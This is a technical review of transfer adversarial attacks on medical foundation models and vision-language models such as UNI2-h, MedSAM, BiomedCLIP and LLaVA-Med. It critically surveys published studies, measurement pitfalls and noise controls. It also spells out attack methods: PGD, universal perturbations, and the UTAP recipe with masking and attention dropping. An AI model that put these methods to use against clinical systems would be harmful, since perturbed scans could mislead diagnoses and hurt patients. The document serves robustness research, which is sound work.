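# Transfer attacks on medical foundation models and medical vision-language models

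## Medical foundation models and how transfer attacks are measured

A medical foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on a broad collection of medical images, often with accompanying text, and that others reuse for many tasks. This general training is called pretraining, and it usually needs no human labels. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, adopts a Stanford University definition based on broad training data and a wide range of later uses.

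Like other neural networks, these models can fail on an image altered too slightly for a person to notice. Computing such an alteration normally requires the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the alteration on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and then shows the altered image to the target, the model they want to mislead. If the target also fails, the attack has transferred. How often this happens depends on the models, on what is supposed to transfer, and to a surprising degree on how researchers count failures.

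### Four kinds of model

Most medical foundation models contain an encoder, which turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A downstream task is a specific use of a pretrained encoder, such as sorting tissue into tumour and normal. For each task, developers train a small component, called a head, on top of the encoder.

Pathology images are scanned slides of stained tissue, far too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts them into small square tiles. *UNI2-h*, an encoder from MahmoodLab at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, has 681 million parameters and turns each tile into 1,536 numbers. The laboratory pretrained it on more than 200 million tiles from the Mass General Brigham hospitals (the model card lists over 350,000 slides in one place and over 300,000 in another).

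Those tiles had no labels. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main parts of the training recipe, DINOv2, for the first UNI model. In self-distillation, two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, process different versions of the same tile, and training pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier states. In masked-image modelling, the student receives a tile with some patches blanked out and learns to predict the teacher's output for the missing patches.

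Hospital tasks built on such an encoder usually keep it frozen, meaning its weights are not updated. For a single tile, the head can be a logistic regression on the 1,536 numbers. For a whole slide, a second small network weighs the embeddings of all the tiles and combines them into one prediction. Retrieval needs no trained head, because the software looks up the stored tiles with the nearest embeddings. Chen and colleagues chose DINOv2 because it works well when frozen, and they tested the first UNI on 33 clinical tasks, including grading cancer, predicting gene mutations and assessing transplanted organs. For segmentation, MahmoodLab recommends fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further.

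Segmentation means outlining something in an image, such as an organ or a tumour. In *Segment anything in medical images*, Ma, He and colleagues (2024) made MedSAM by fine-tuning the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model. In this report, a descendant is any model made by fine-tuning, adapting or distilling another, so MedSAM is a descendant of SAM. The user draws a box around the structure of interest. An image encoder converts the scan into a grid of embeddings, a prompt encoder converts the corners of the box into embeddings, and a mask decoder combines the two to produce an outline. Ma and colleagues left the prompt encoder unchanged and updated the image encoder and decoder, about 94 million weights, using data from a collection of 1,570,263 pairs of images and expert outlines from ten types of imaging. A hospital can use MedSAM without training a head, because the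 box specifies what to outline. On the same CT slice, one box can select the liver and another a tumour inside it. The more recent *Medical SAM3* (2026) takes a text prompt, such as the name of the structure.

BiomedCLIP, from Microsoft Research, works with images and text together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, collected 15 million figures with their captions from articles in PubMed Central and trained two encoders, one for images and one for text, to place both in the same embedding space. Training takes a batch of pairs and compares every image with every caption. If uᵢ is the embedding of image i and vⱼ the embedding of caption j, the loss for image i in its usual form is

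loss(i) = −log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

with a mirror-image term for the captions. Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point the same way, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when an image lies close to its own caption and far from the others. After that, classification can do without labelled examples: the user writes a short description of each diagnosis, and the system picks the one whose embedding lies nearest to that of the scan. Retrieval works the same way. In a search over 725,739 held-out pairs, the correct match came among the first five results more than 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also trained linear heads on the image encoder, with as little as 1% of the labels.

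Generative assistants answer questions about a scan in ordinary sentences. In *LLaVA-Med*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters through a linear projection, a single matrix that converts image features into vectors the language model accepts as words. They first trained only the projection, on 600,000 captioned figures, and then trained the projection and the language model together on conversations about 60,000 images. GPT-4 had written these conversations from the captions and article text, without access to the images. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout.

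Sources differ on which image encoder LLaVA-Med used. Li and colleagues used the general-purpose CLIP encoder by default and tried BiomedCLIP as a variant, with slightly better results. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) also lists CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the encoder and BiomedCLIP as a possible substitute. But Zhang and colleagues describe LLaVA-Med as built around BiomedCLIP. The difference matters for a transfer study because an attack computed on BiomedCLIP would face the same encoder in one version of LLaVA-Med and a different one in the other.

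### The attack in symbols

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give a compact statement of the threat model. They worked with everyday photographs, but the definitions carry over to scans. Let x be the image, y the correct answer, s the surrogate, and L a loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(s(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

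and then runs the target t on x + δ. The target does not appear in the maximisation.

L depends on the model. For a classifier, L is usually the loss used in training. For segmentation, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, used attacks that reduce the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one. A bare encoder has no labels, so the attacker can maximise the distance between the embeddings of the altered and original images. For an assistant, L can measure how improbable the correct sentence has become.

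The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets a pixel with the value 120 take any value from 112 to 128. Some researchers write only the numerator, so the "16" in Awad and colleagues' benchmark means 16/255. On medical images, the same budget can correspond to different physical changes. A CT scanner records density in Hounsfield units over a range of thousands, and preprocessing rescales a chosen window of that range to 0 to 255. With the windows that Ma and colleagues used, a budget of 8/255 corresponds to about 2.5 Hounsfield units in a brain image, 12.5 in soft tissue and 47 in the lung.

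Exact maximisation is out of reach for a large network, and the standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from the clean image and repeats one small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(s(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇L has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the direction in which changing that value would raise the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1. The attacker then moves each pixel value by the step size α in that direction. If this puts a value more than ε from its original, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 120 reaches 128 after four upward steps. A fifth step would make it 130, so the projection returns it to 128. Awad and colleagues note that α is generally ε divided by the number of steps, in which case the steps can never add up to more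 than ε and the projection changes nothing.

Attacks differ in the access they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and gradients, so s and t are the same model. In a query-based attack, the attacker has no weights but repeatedly sends images to the target and adjusts the perturbation based on its outputs. In a strict transfer attack, the attacker sends nothing to the target until the image is ready. Suitable surrogates are fairly easy to obtain. MahmoodLab lets registered users with an institutional email address request the weights of UNI2-h for non-commercial research, and Zhang and colleagues released BiomedCLIP openly.

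Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer y*, so the attacker minimises L(s(x + δ), y*) instead of maximising the loss on the correct answer. For a classifier with two classes, such as tumour and normal, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer. In the 108-way cancer classification on which Chen and colleagues tested UNI, any of 107 wrong answers would count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one would for a targeted attack.

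### Four meanings of transfer

So far, "transfer" has meant transfer across models. For instance, an attacker computes a perturbation on UNI2-h and feeds the perturbed image to a pathology encoder from another laboratory. Differences in preprocessing can interfere with transfer. The published recipe for UNI2-h resizes images to 224 pixels a side, while MedSAM takes 1,024, so a perturbation computed at one size must still work after resampling to the other.

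Researchers also use "transfer" when a perturbation computed on some images works on new ones. The extreme case is a universal perturbation, one pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Such an attack can still be white-box, because the model may be the same throughout.

In transfer across tasks, the attacker has the encoder but not the heads trained on it. For example, an attacker might perturb a tile to change its UNI2-h embedding as much as possible, and a tumour classifier and a mutation predictor that both use frozen UNI2-h might then fail on it. The attacker had all 681 million of the encoder's weights, and a linear head for two classes adds only 1,537, one for each number in the embedding and a constant. This is closer to a white-box attack with a small part missing than to a black-box attack, and it does not show whether the attack would work on an encoder the attacker lacks.

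The last kind of transfer is between prompts. A perturbation computed against MedSAM with one box may or may not spoil the outline when a radiologist draws a slightly different box, and one computed while LLaVA-Med answers "Is there a fracture?" may have no effect on "Describe this image". The attacker may know the model's weights fully in this case too. An experiment can combine several kinds of transfer, and a high transfer rate for one is weak evidence about the others.

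### Counting failures

Suppose a classifier labels 970 of 1,000 scans correctly before a transfer attack and 500 correctly after it. Its accuracy falls from 97% to 50%, a drop of 47 percentage points. One common definition of attack success rate is the share of initially correct scans that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel. That share is 470 of 970, or 48.5%, if none of the 30 initial errors became correct, and 500 of 970, or 51.5%, if all of them did. Other researchers count every wrong answer after the attack, including scans the classifier got wrong to begin with, which gives 50%.

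These figures are close because the classifier started near 100% accuracy. They differ more for a weaker classifier. The table compares the example with a second invented classifier, again on the assumption that no wrong answer becomes right.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 97% | 60% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 50% | 30% |
| Drop in percentage points | 47 | 30 |
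| Share of initially correct images lost | 48.5% | 50% |
| Share of all images wrong after the attack | 50% | 70% |

A looks more fragile than B by the drop in accuracy, but B looks slightly more fragile by the share of correct images lost and much more fragile by the measure in the last row. Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy on attacked images, where lower accuracy means stronger transfer. This measure is clear, but it should be reported with the clean accuracy, because a target that was inaccurate before the attack will seem vulnerable.

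Segmentation has no single right or wrong answer per image. The usual measure is the Dice score, twice the area that the model's outline S shares with the expert's outline G, divided by the sum of the two areas:

Dice = 2|G ∩ S| / (|G| + |S|)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and many papers multiply it by 100. Malik and colleagues also used the 95% Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the two boundaries lie while ignoring the worst 5% of points. They called their summary figures attack success rates, but these are average drops in Dice and average increases in distance, not the percentage of images successfully attacked. A Dice success rate of 40 means that the score fell by 40 points on average, which could reflect moderate damage to every scan or severe damage to a few. Their printed formula also takes absolute values, which would count an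 accidental improvement as damage. But some of the reported figures are negative, so the actual calculation presumably kept the sign.

The same boundary error lowers the Dice score more for small structures than for large ones. In the training data of *Medical SAM3*, the median outlined area ranges from 58 pixels for cell nuclei in electron microscopy to more than a million in chest radiographs. If the model's outline lies one pixel inside the true edge all the way round, a circular structure of 58 pixels scores about 0.74 and one of a million pixels about 0.998. The average drop in Dice across several tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included.

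Free text is harder still to score. For open questions, Li and colleagues measured recall, the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the assistant's reply. An attack that turned "pneumonia" into "no pneumonia" would leave recall at 100%. For longer conversations, they used GPT-4 as a judge and gave it the caption and related text but not the image. GPT-4 wrote its own reference answer and graded both that answer and the assistant's from 1 to 10. The score was the assistant's grade divided by the reference answer's grade. LLaVA-Med's best version scored 50.2% on 193 questions. This is not the share of answers that were right, and a drop in the score after an attack can't be converted directly into a number of misdiagnoses. The score could also change with a different judge model or different grading instructions, even if the assistant stayed the same.

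Before researchers can attribute any of these numbers to the attack, they need to know what random noise within the same budget does to the same images. In the earlier example, a classifier fell from 97% to 50% under attack. If noise alone lowers it to 95%, nearly all the damage comes from the pattern the attacker computed on the surrogate. If noise lowers it to 60%, most of the damage would have happened without a surrogate, and only about 10 points are evidence of transfer (a rough subtraction, because the effects need not add up). Malik and colleagues included this control. On one abdominal CT dataset, a PGD attack lowered its own surrogate's score by 43.66 Dice points and a different network's score by 1.06, while noise lowered the second network's score by 0.50.

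The noise has to match the attack in the average size of its pixel changes as well as in the maximum allowed. PGD tends to change many pixels by nearly the maximum, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −8 and +8 changes a pixel by only 4 on average. A stricter control changes every pixel by the full 8, up or down at random, or shuffles the attack's own perturbation among the pixels. For assistants that choose their words partly at random, researchers also need to ask the same question about the same clean image several times to measure how much the score varies by chance.

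## Why a shared encoder might spread an attack

Shared pretraining widens the attack surface, meaning the range of systems an attacker can reach, if a shared encoder's weights are public and one perturbed scan can mislead every system built on that encoder. This argument contains four claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Four claims and what would count against them

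| | Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | One perturbation harms many tasks that use the same frozen encoder | Most heads lose no more accuracy than under noise of the same size |
| (b) | Public weights give attackers a surrogate close to the target | A surrogate unrelated to the target's encoder produces equally strong attacks |
| (c) | Separately trained foundation models learn similar features, so attacks pass between them | Attacks between such models do no more than noise, or an ordinary classifier works equally well as the surrogate |
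| (d) | Models built on a shared encoder are more exposed than separately trained specialist models | Specialists with similar clean accuracy fail as often, under the same budget and for the same effort |

To test whether one attack spreads across heads that share an encoder, researchers have to run several heads on the same perturbed images. Attacking each head separately would only show that each head is vulnerable.

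Claim (b) matters most when a hospital has fine-tuned a public encoder and keeps the new weights private. A high success rate for attacks computed on the public weights doesn't establish the claim, because an attacker without those weights might have done as well with another model. Claim (c) has a similar complication. Attacks computed on UNI2-h might work on another laboratory's pathology encoder, but if attacks computed on a small classifier of everyday photographs work just as well, large-scale pretraining is not the reason.

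Only (d) compares shared encoders with separate specialist models, and it could be false even if the other three were true, since specialist models are vulnerable too. The answer also depends on what counts as exposure. If an attacker can break each of five specialist models with a different perturbation, each task is as exposed as it would be with five heads on one encoder. But the attacker has to make five perturbations, and a single altered scan that passes through all five systems might mislead only one of them.

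### The linear case

The simplest possible encoder multiplies the image by a matrix. Take an image x with three pixel values and an encoder f(x) = Wx that produces two features, where the rows of W are

w₁ = (1, 2, −1)
w₂ = (0, 1, 1)

Since W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, a perturbation δ moves the features by Wδ, whatever the image. For δ = (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the two features move by

w₁·δ = 1(0.1) + 2(0.1) − 1(−0.1) = 0.4
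w₂·δ = 0(0.1) + 1(0.1) + 1(−0.1) = 0

The attack shifts the first feature by 0.4 but leaves the second unchanged, so it doesn't affect a head that uses only the second. Yet with a budget of 0.1 per pixel value, no perturbation moves the whole embedding further, and only the same perturbation with all signs reversed moves it as far. An attacker who maximises the distance between embeddings without knowing the heads can therefore change the embedding as much as the budget allows and still not affect a particular task.

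The attacker could instead choose (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which moves both features by 0.2. This affects both heads but halves the effect on the first. The smaller shift changes a label only if the image lies close enough to the decision threshold. If the first head labels a tile as tumour when its score exceeds zero, a tile that scores −0.3 changes label after a shift of 0.4 but not after 0.2.

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the encoder and the 2 in the first row falls to 1.5. The old perturbation moves the new feature by 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.35, so the attacker keeps seven-eighths of the original effect without seeing the new weights. This is the reasoning behind (b). A separately trained encoder might have an unrelated row, such as (−1, 1, 1). The same perturbation then moves the feature by −0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.1, a quarter as far and in the opposite direction. Changing each pixel by 0.1 up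 or down at random would move that feature by 0.15 on average, in one direction or the other, so a shift of this size is no evidence of transfer.

A small similarity between models can help an attack transfer much more in a full-size image than in the three-pixel example. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Assume that all entries in a row have the same size and differ only in sign. A perturbation that matches all the signs then moves the feature nearly 500 times as far as random noise does on average, because its contributions add up while those of noise mostly cancel. If a second encoder's row has the same sign as the first at just 51% of the positions, the perturbation has only 2% of its original effect on that encoder, but this is still about ten times the average effect of noise. A transfer attack can therefore have a much larger effect than the noise control and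 still be far too weak to change a diagnosis.

### What changes when the encoder is nonlinear

Real encoders have many layers with nonlinear steps between them. For a small perturbation, the linear picture survives as an approximation:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel value. It takes the place of W but changes from image to image, so a perturbation that moves one tile's embedding a long way may barely move another's. Every perturbation is universal in the linear case, but the evidence for universal perturbations in real encoders comes from experiments, which have reported them for pathology images as well as photographs.

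The approximation also gets worse as the perturbation grows. PGD deals with this by recomputing the surrogate's gradient at every step, but later steps can exploit details of the surrogate's curvature that the target does not share. An attack may therefore keep getting stronger on the surrogate without getting stronger on the target.

In fine-tuning, a small change to one layer's weights alters what the next layer receives, and the effects can accumulate or cancel, so we can't directly infer how much transfer is lost from the size of the weight change. Researchers have stated a formal proposition about how the gradients of the original SAM and a fine-tuned version deviate. The system after the encoder may also be nonlinear. For example, a large shift in the embedding of one pathology tile may have no effect on the prediction for the whole slide.

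### How easily medical embeddings move

For any of the four claims to matter clinically, small changes to a scan must be able to move its embedding. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, tested this on two medical vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. For each image, they picked a second image with a different diagnosis and searched for a perturbation that would move the first embedding onto the second:

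minimise ½ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_target)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

MIL-VT's accuracy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6% on APTOS2019, a dataset of retinal photographs labelled with five grades of diabetic eye disease. The altered images' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 to those of the original images and 0.84 to those of the images they were imitating. Raising the perturbation limit ε from 0.02 (about 5/255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1) to 0.10 made almost no difference. On a second retinal dataset, labelled only as normal or diseased, accuracy fell from 87.2% to about 27%. The other model, MedViT, lost 73 percentage points of accuracy on blood cells and 23 on skin lesions.

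These are white-box attacks. Shams and colleagues suggest that the attack can transfer to models with similar core architectures, but they did not test this. Adding Gaussian noise to the altered images often changed the predicted label again, much more often than it did for the originals. This gives some reason to doubt that the attack would transfer, because a perturbation whose effect ordinary noise can undo may depend on fine details of this particular model. That is only a conjecture, since adding noise to an image is different from changing the model.

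Results on chest X-rays are less dramatic. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) froze four encoders from the JEPA family, which learn to predict the embeddings of hidden image regions from the visible ones. Three were trained on radiology images and one, I-JEPA, on everyday photographs. They trained a small head on each encoder to detect 14 findings. They then attacked the models using repeated queries instead of gradients, and also tried adding noise and changing brightness and contrast. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

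I-JEPA was affected most. A query-based attack lowered its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.53, and strong Gaussian noise reduced the cosine similarity between clean and altered embeddings to 0.33. For the three radiology encoders, the SPSA attack, which estimates a damaging direction from random trial changes, left AUROC unchanged to two decimal places. Making the images much brighter did more harm, lowering one encoder's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.53. These results are not enough to conclude that radiology pretraining protects against attacks, because SPSA only roughly approximates a gradient and the encoders' clean scores of 0.58 to 0.63 left little performance to lose.

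As in the linear example, how far the embedding moved was a poor guide to the harm. For brightness and contrast, similarity was often lowest at the mildest settings, while AUROC kept falling as the changes got stronger. The head also made a difference. When Mansur and colleagues kept I-JEPA's encoder the same but trained its head further on a mixture of clean and altered X-rays, the head reached 0.70 under the query-based attack that had reduced the original head to 0.53. This shows that two heads on one encoder need not fail together, but it doesn't refute (a), because the second head had been trained on this kind of alteration. Neither study used a surrogate, so both measure how fragile the embeddings are, not transfer.

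### Attacks computed on an open model

The most direct tests of the shared-encoder argument use everyday photographs and CLIP, the general image-text model whose training method BiomedCLIP follows. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked 20 systems built on CLIP: eleven for segmentation, six for object detection and three for captioning, two of which also answer questions. The attacker had a public CLIP image encoder but no labels and no access to the target systems.

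Their attack addresses the problem of the unaffected head by disturbing everything a head might read. Let fₗₚ(x) be the features of patch p in layer l. The attacker solves

minimise Σₗ Σₚ cos( fₗₚ(x + δ), fₗₚ(x) ), with ε = 8/255

which turns the features of every patch in every layer away from their original direction. It took 250 steps per image, with random resizing along the way so that the perturbation would survive different input sizes. Both precautions mattered. On CAT-Seg, a segmentation system, the full attack cut the score from 46.2 to 4.2. An attack on the final layer alone left 11.2, as did the full attack without resizing. The score here is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes and multiplied by 100.

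The best attack also cut detection to 29% of the clean score for object classes used in training and to 14% for new classes, where the systems rely more on CLIP's own features. Question answering held up better, keeping 67% of its clean accuracy. For LLaVA, the general assistant that LLaVA-Med adapts, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 37.6%. Hu and colleagues suspect that such assistants answer partly from the wording of the question. Encoder size is a less likely explanation, because although LLaVA's image encoder is larger than either surrogate, segmentation systems with similarly large encoders lost far more.

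This is good evidence for (a), at least for photographs, because an attack that uses no information about the tasks damaged all four systems. However, the scores are averages for each system, and Hu and colleagues illustrate simultaneous failure with example images, so the figures don't give the share of images on which every system failed. Some cases are also close to white-box. The score of FC-CLIP, a segmentation system with a frozen CLIP encoder, dropped from 63.2 to 0.6 when the surrogate had the same ConvNeXt-L architecture as FC-CLIP's encoder.

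For (b), the useful experiment compares two surrogates with the same architecture, ViT-B. One is a CLIP encoder, and the other is a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Target system and its encoder | Clean score | Attack from CLIP | Attack from ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg, ViT-B | 46.2 | 4.2 | 24.4 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-L | 50.4 | 22.4 | 36.9 |
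| SED, ConvNeXt-B | 46.2 | 11.6 | 25.5 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 63.2 | 34.4 | 52.4 |

CLIP was the better surrogate in every case, even for targets with a different architecture, though attacks made with the ImageNet classifier still lowered scores considerably. A simpler attack that only reduces the spread of the same CLIP encoder's features left the first system with a score of 42.1, so a distortion of up to 8/255 does not by itself explain scores in the twenties.

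CLIP may work better in this comparison because the targets are related to it, or because it learned from far more varied data and is a stronger surrogate against any target. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing both surrogates against systems unrelated to CLIP. Another result in the study supports the idea that fine-tuning preserves most of the vulnerability. Hu and colleagues also used a ConvNeXt-L CLIP encoder that had been further trained on ImageNet. Its attacks were slightly stronger than the original encoder's against four of seven targets and slightly weaker against three. The fine-tuned model was the surrogate here, whereas in the hospital's situation it is the target, but the two encoders were evidently still close.

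### Many surrogates and one perturbation

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single universal perturbation, limited to 12/255, that would work on CLIP encoders the attacker had never used. They drew surrogates from pools of 16, 32 or 64 public encoders. Each optimization step used only a few surrogates, chosen mainly because the current perturbation had moved their embeddings least, with some preference for those rarely used before. They then tested the perturbation on nine other CLIP encoders and four assistants whose image encoders were not in the pools.

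Their success rate is the relative fall in the task's score, so halving any score counts as 50%.

| Surrogates in the pool | Classification, average of eight datasets | ImageNet classification | LLaVA captions | BLIP2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

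Most of the gain for classification comes from the first 16 encoders. Picking encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave 66.9%, which is 18.5 points above a single surrogate and only 2.3 points below the full method. These figures suggest that variety among the surrogates matters much more than the order in which the attacker uses them, although Huang and colleagues credit their rule for choosing encoders as the main reason for the attack's success.

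The nine test encoders came from several developers and differed in architecture, training data and loss, so this is fairly strong evidence for (c) within the CLIP family. Perturbations from vision transformers worked on convolutional encoders, but those from convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers, so testing only one direction between two medical encoders could mislead. The drop in accuracy also varied widely between assistants. With the largest pool, BLIP2 lost 53.7% of its accuracy on one set of questions and MiniGPT-4 lost 17.6%.

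It is unclear how far this carries over to medical encoders. CLIP encoders trained on satellite images yielded patterns that looked like satellite images, which suggests that the perturbation depends on the pretraining data. A pattern from general CLIP encoders might therefore have less effect on an encoder trained on tissue images or X-rays, even if both were trained with the same loss.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that foundation models are especially good surrogates. An earlier universal perturbation, computed on a group of ordinary image classifiers, scored 50.8% on the nine CLIP encoders, slightly above the 48.4% from a single CLIP surrogate. Huang and colleagues took the older patterns from public repositories instead of recomputing them, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Still, the result seems to conflict with the large advantage that Hu and colleagues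 found for CLIP. Hu and colleagues used one classifier and fitted a separate perturbation to each image, whereas the older universal perturbation was computed on several classifiers and applied to all images. Either difference could explain the conflict.

### The specialist comparison

Every target in these two studies contains an image encoder from large-scale image-text training, so neither study can show whether such systems are more exposed than specialist models. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, come closer because their targets need not have any connection to CLIP. They used one public CLIP model to compute universal, targeted perturbations and tested them on 85 classifiers across four standard photograph datasets. The attacker supplies the class names, and the perturbation moves CLIP's image embedding in the direction from the original class name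 to the chosen one. The best success rates, rather than averages over the 85 models, were 99.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 85.1% on ImageNet.

For (d), this result confirms that a public foundation model can be a powerful tool for attackers. But if the tool also works on classifiers trained separately, avoiding foundation models offers less protection than one might hope. When CLIP did not recognize a class name, Xu and colleagues found that as few as four example images per class could replace the name, with a success rate still above 90%. Unfamiliar medical vocabulary alone may therefore not be much of an obstacle, although their four datasets contain no scans.

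Medical specialists may have more in common than "separately trained" suggests. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that attacks between two classifiers were stronger when both were pretrained on ImageNet than when both started from random weights, for eye photographs (target AUROC 0.00 against 0.44) and chest X-rays (0.31 against 0.48). For pathology, they were weaker (0.61 against 0.41). Transfer also weakened when the surrogate and target had the same architecture but learned from different medical images. A fair test of (d) therefore has to report how the specialists were initialized, because a group that started from the same ImageNet weights already has a shared ancestor.

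## Pathology encoders tested against one another

Pathology is a good field for testing claim (c), that separately trained foundation models learn features similar enough for attacks to transfer between them. Several hospitals and companies have trained large encoders on their own slide collections, and these encoders all take tiles of stained tissue as input.

Attacks on pathology models are older than these encoders. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) fooled a single tumour classifier, which had an AUROC above 0.95, using changes that neither laypeople nor trained pathologists could see. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attack on one large encoder also works on others. The group, based mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles,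 computed one fixed pattern on UNI2-h and tested it on six more pathology encoders. A 2025 preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, reported an earlier version of the study. The journal version keeps the main accuracy figures, revises one result and adds several experiments.

### Making one pattern for every tile

Let f(x) be the embedding that UNI2-h produces for tile x, and let p be the pattern. Wang and colleagues call their method UTAP, for universal and transferable adversarial perturbation. It solves

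minimise the average of cos( f(x + M ⊙ p), f(x) ) over tiles x and random masks M, subject to |pᵢ| ≤ 20/255 for every pixel value i

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The cosine similarity is 1 for an unchanged tile, and the search tries to turn the embedding as far as possible from its original direction. No labels or heads appear in the formula, so the attacker need not know what a hospital uses the encoder for.

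Computing the pattern from 900 tiles of colorectal tissue took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using up to 100,000 tiles brought no significant improvement. Changing the objective made more difference. When Wang and colleagues instead maximised cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a classifier, the attack transferred noticeably worse to every other encoder. This is probably because maximising cross-entropy pushes tiles across the decision boundaries of one particular head, and a head on another encoder has different boundaries.

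The mask M hides part of the pattern at each step. UNI2-h divides a tile of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the mask leaves the pattern in place on 130 of them, chosen at random. Any two given patches therefore both carry the pattern in about a quarter of the steps. Any ten given patches all carry it in about one step in a thousand, or roughly twice in the 1,800 steps of the run. A pattern that works only if ten particular patches change together might exploit a peculiarity of UNI2-h, but it has almost no chance to develop.

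Attention dropping also keeps the search from relying on details of the surrogate. In a transformer, patches exchange information through attention. The output for patch i is a weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, in which vⱼ carries the content of patch j and the weight aᵢⱼ depends on how well the two patches match. A small change to the image alters both, so the output changes by approximately

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Δvⱼ + Σⱼ Δaᵢⱼ vⱼ

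Attention dropping removes the second sum from the gradient, so the search concentrates on the content of each patch. Wang and colleagues describe this as setting the gradient of the attention operations to zero. They presumably mean only the attention weights, because the embedding they attack summarizes the whole tile and depends on the patches only through attention. If they blocked the first sum as well, no gradient would reach the pixels.

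Masking and attention dropping both discard information about UNI2-h, so they weaken the attack on it. Without either of them, the attack was stronger on UNI2-h and weaker on the other encoders. Masking seems to matter more, since the version with only attention dropping transferred worst.

The step size involves a similar trade-off. Wang and colleagues set it with a factor θ, which limits how far a pixel value can move over the whole run to θ times the budget. At their setting of 10, each step changes a value by about 0.11 on the 0–255 scale, or 200 over 1,800 steps. Raising θ kept strengthening the attack on UNI2-h, but transfer peaked at 10 and then declined. If they chose 10 because of this result, they used the targets' accuracy to tune the attack. An attacker in a strict transfer setting could not do this, so the reported transfer may be slightly overstated.

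### One pattern against seven encoders

For each encoder, Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on unaltered tiles to recognise nine classes, including fat, mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon lining and tumour. They then added the UNI2-h pattern to test tiles from 50 other patients.

| Encoder | Accuracy on clean tiles | Accuracy with the pattern | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
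| UNI2-h (surrogate) | 97.37% | 12.27% | 85.1 |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% | 71.7 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% | 47.7 |

The accuracy of Virchow, the predecessor of Virchow2, fell to 24.5%. Random guessing among nine equally common classes would give 11%, so UNI2-h's accuracy was close to chance. In a two-dimensional projection, the embeddings of the attacked tiles form one tight cluster instead of separating by tissue class. A linear head can't distinguish tiles whose embeddings are nearly the same. Smooth muscle was the most resistant class, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its even texture.

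As a control, they added random noise drawn uniformly between −20 and +20, and accuracy barely changed on any of the encoders. This noise is weaker than the pattern, which has many values at the limit of 20, but random noise as strong as the pattern would have to be far more harmful to cause drops of 48 to 85 points.

Wang and colleagues also compared UTAP with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a separate perturbation for each image by taking a single step along the sign of the gradient. Although FGSM is a fairly weak attack, it lowered the surrogate, UNI2-h, to 67.2% and Virchow2 to 70.5%, so Virchow2 lost nearly as many points as UNI2-h.

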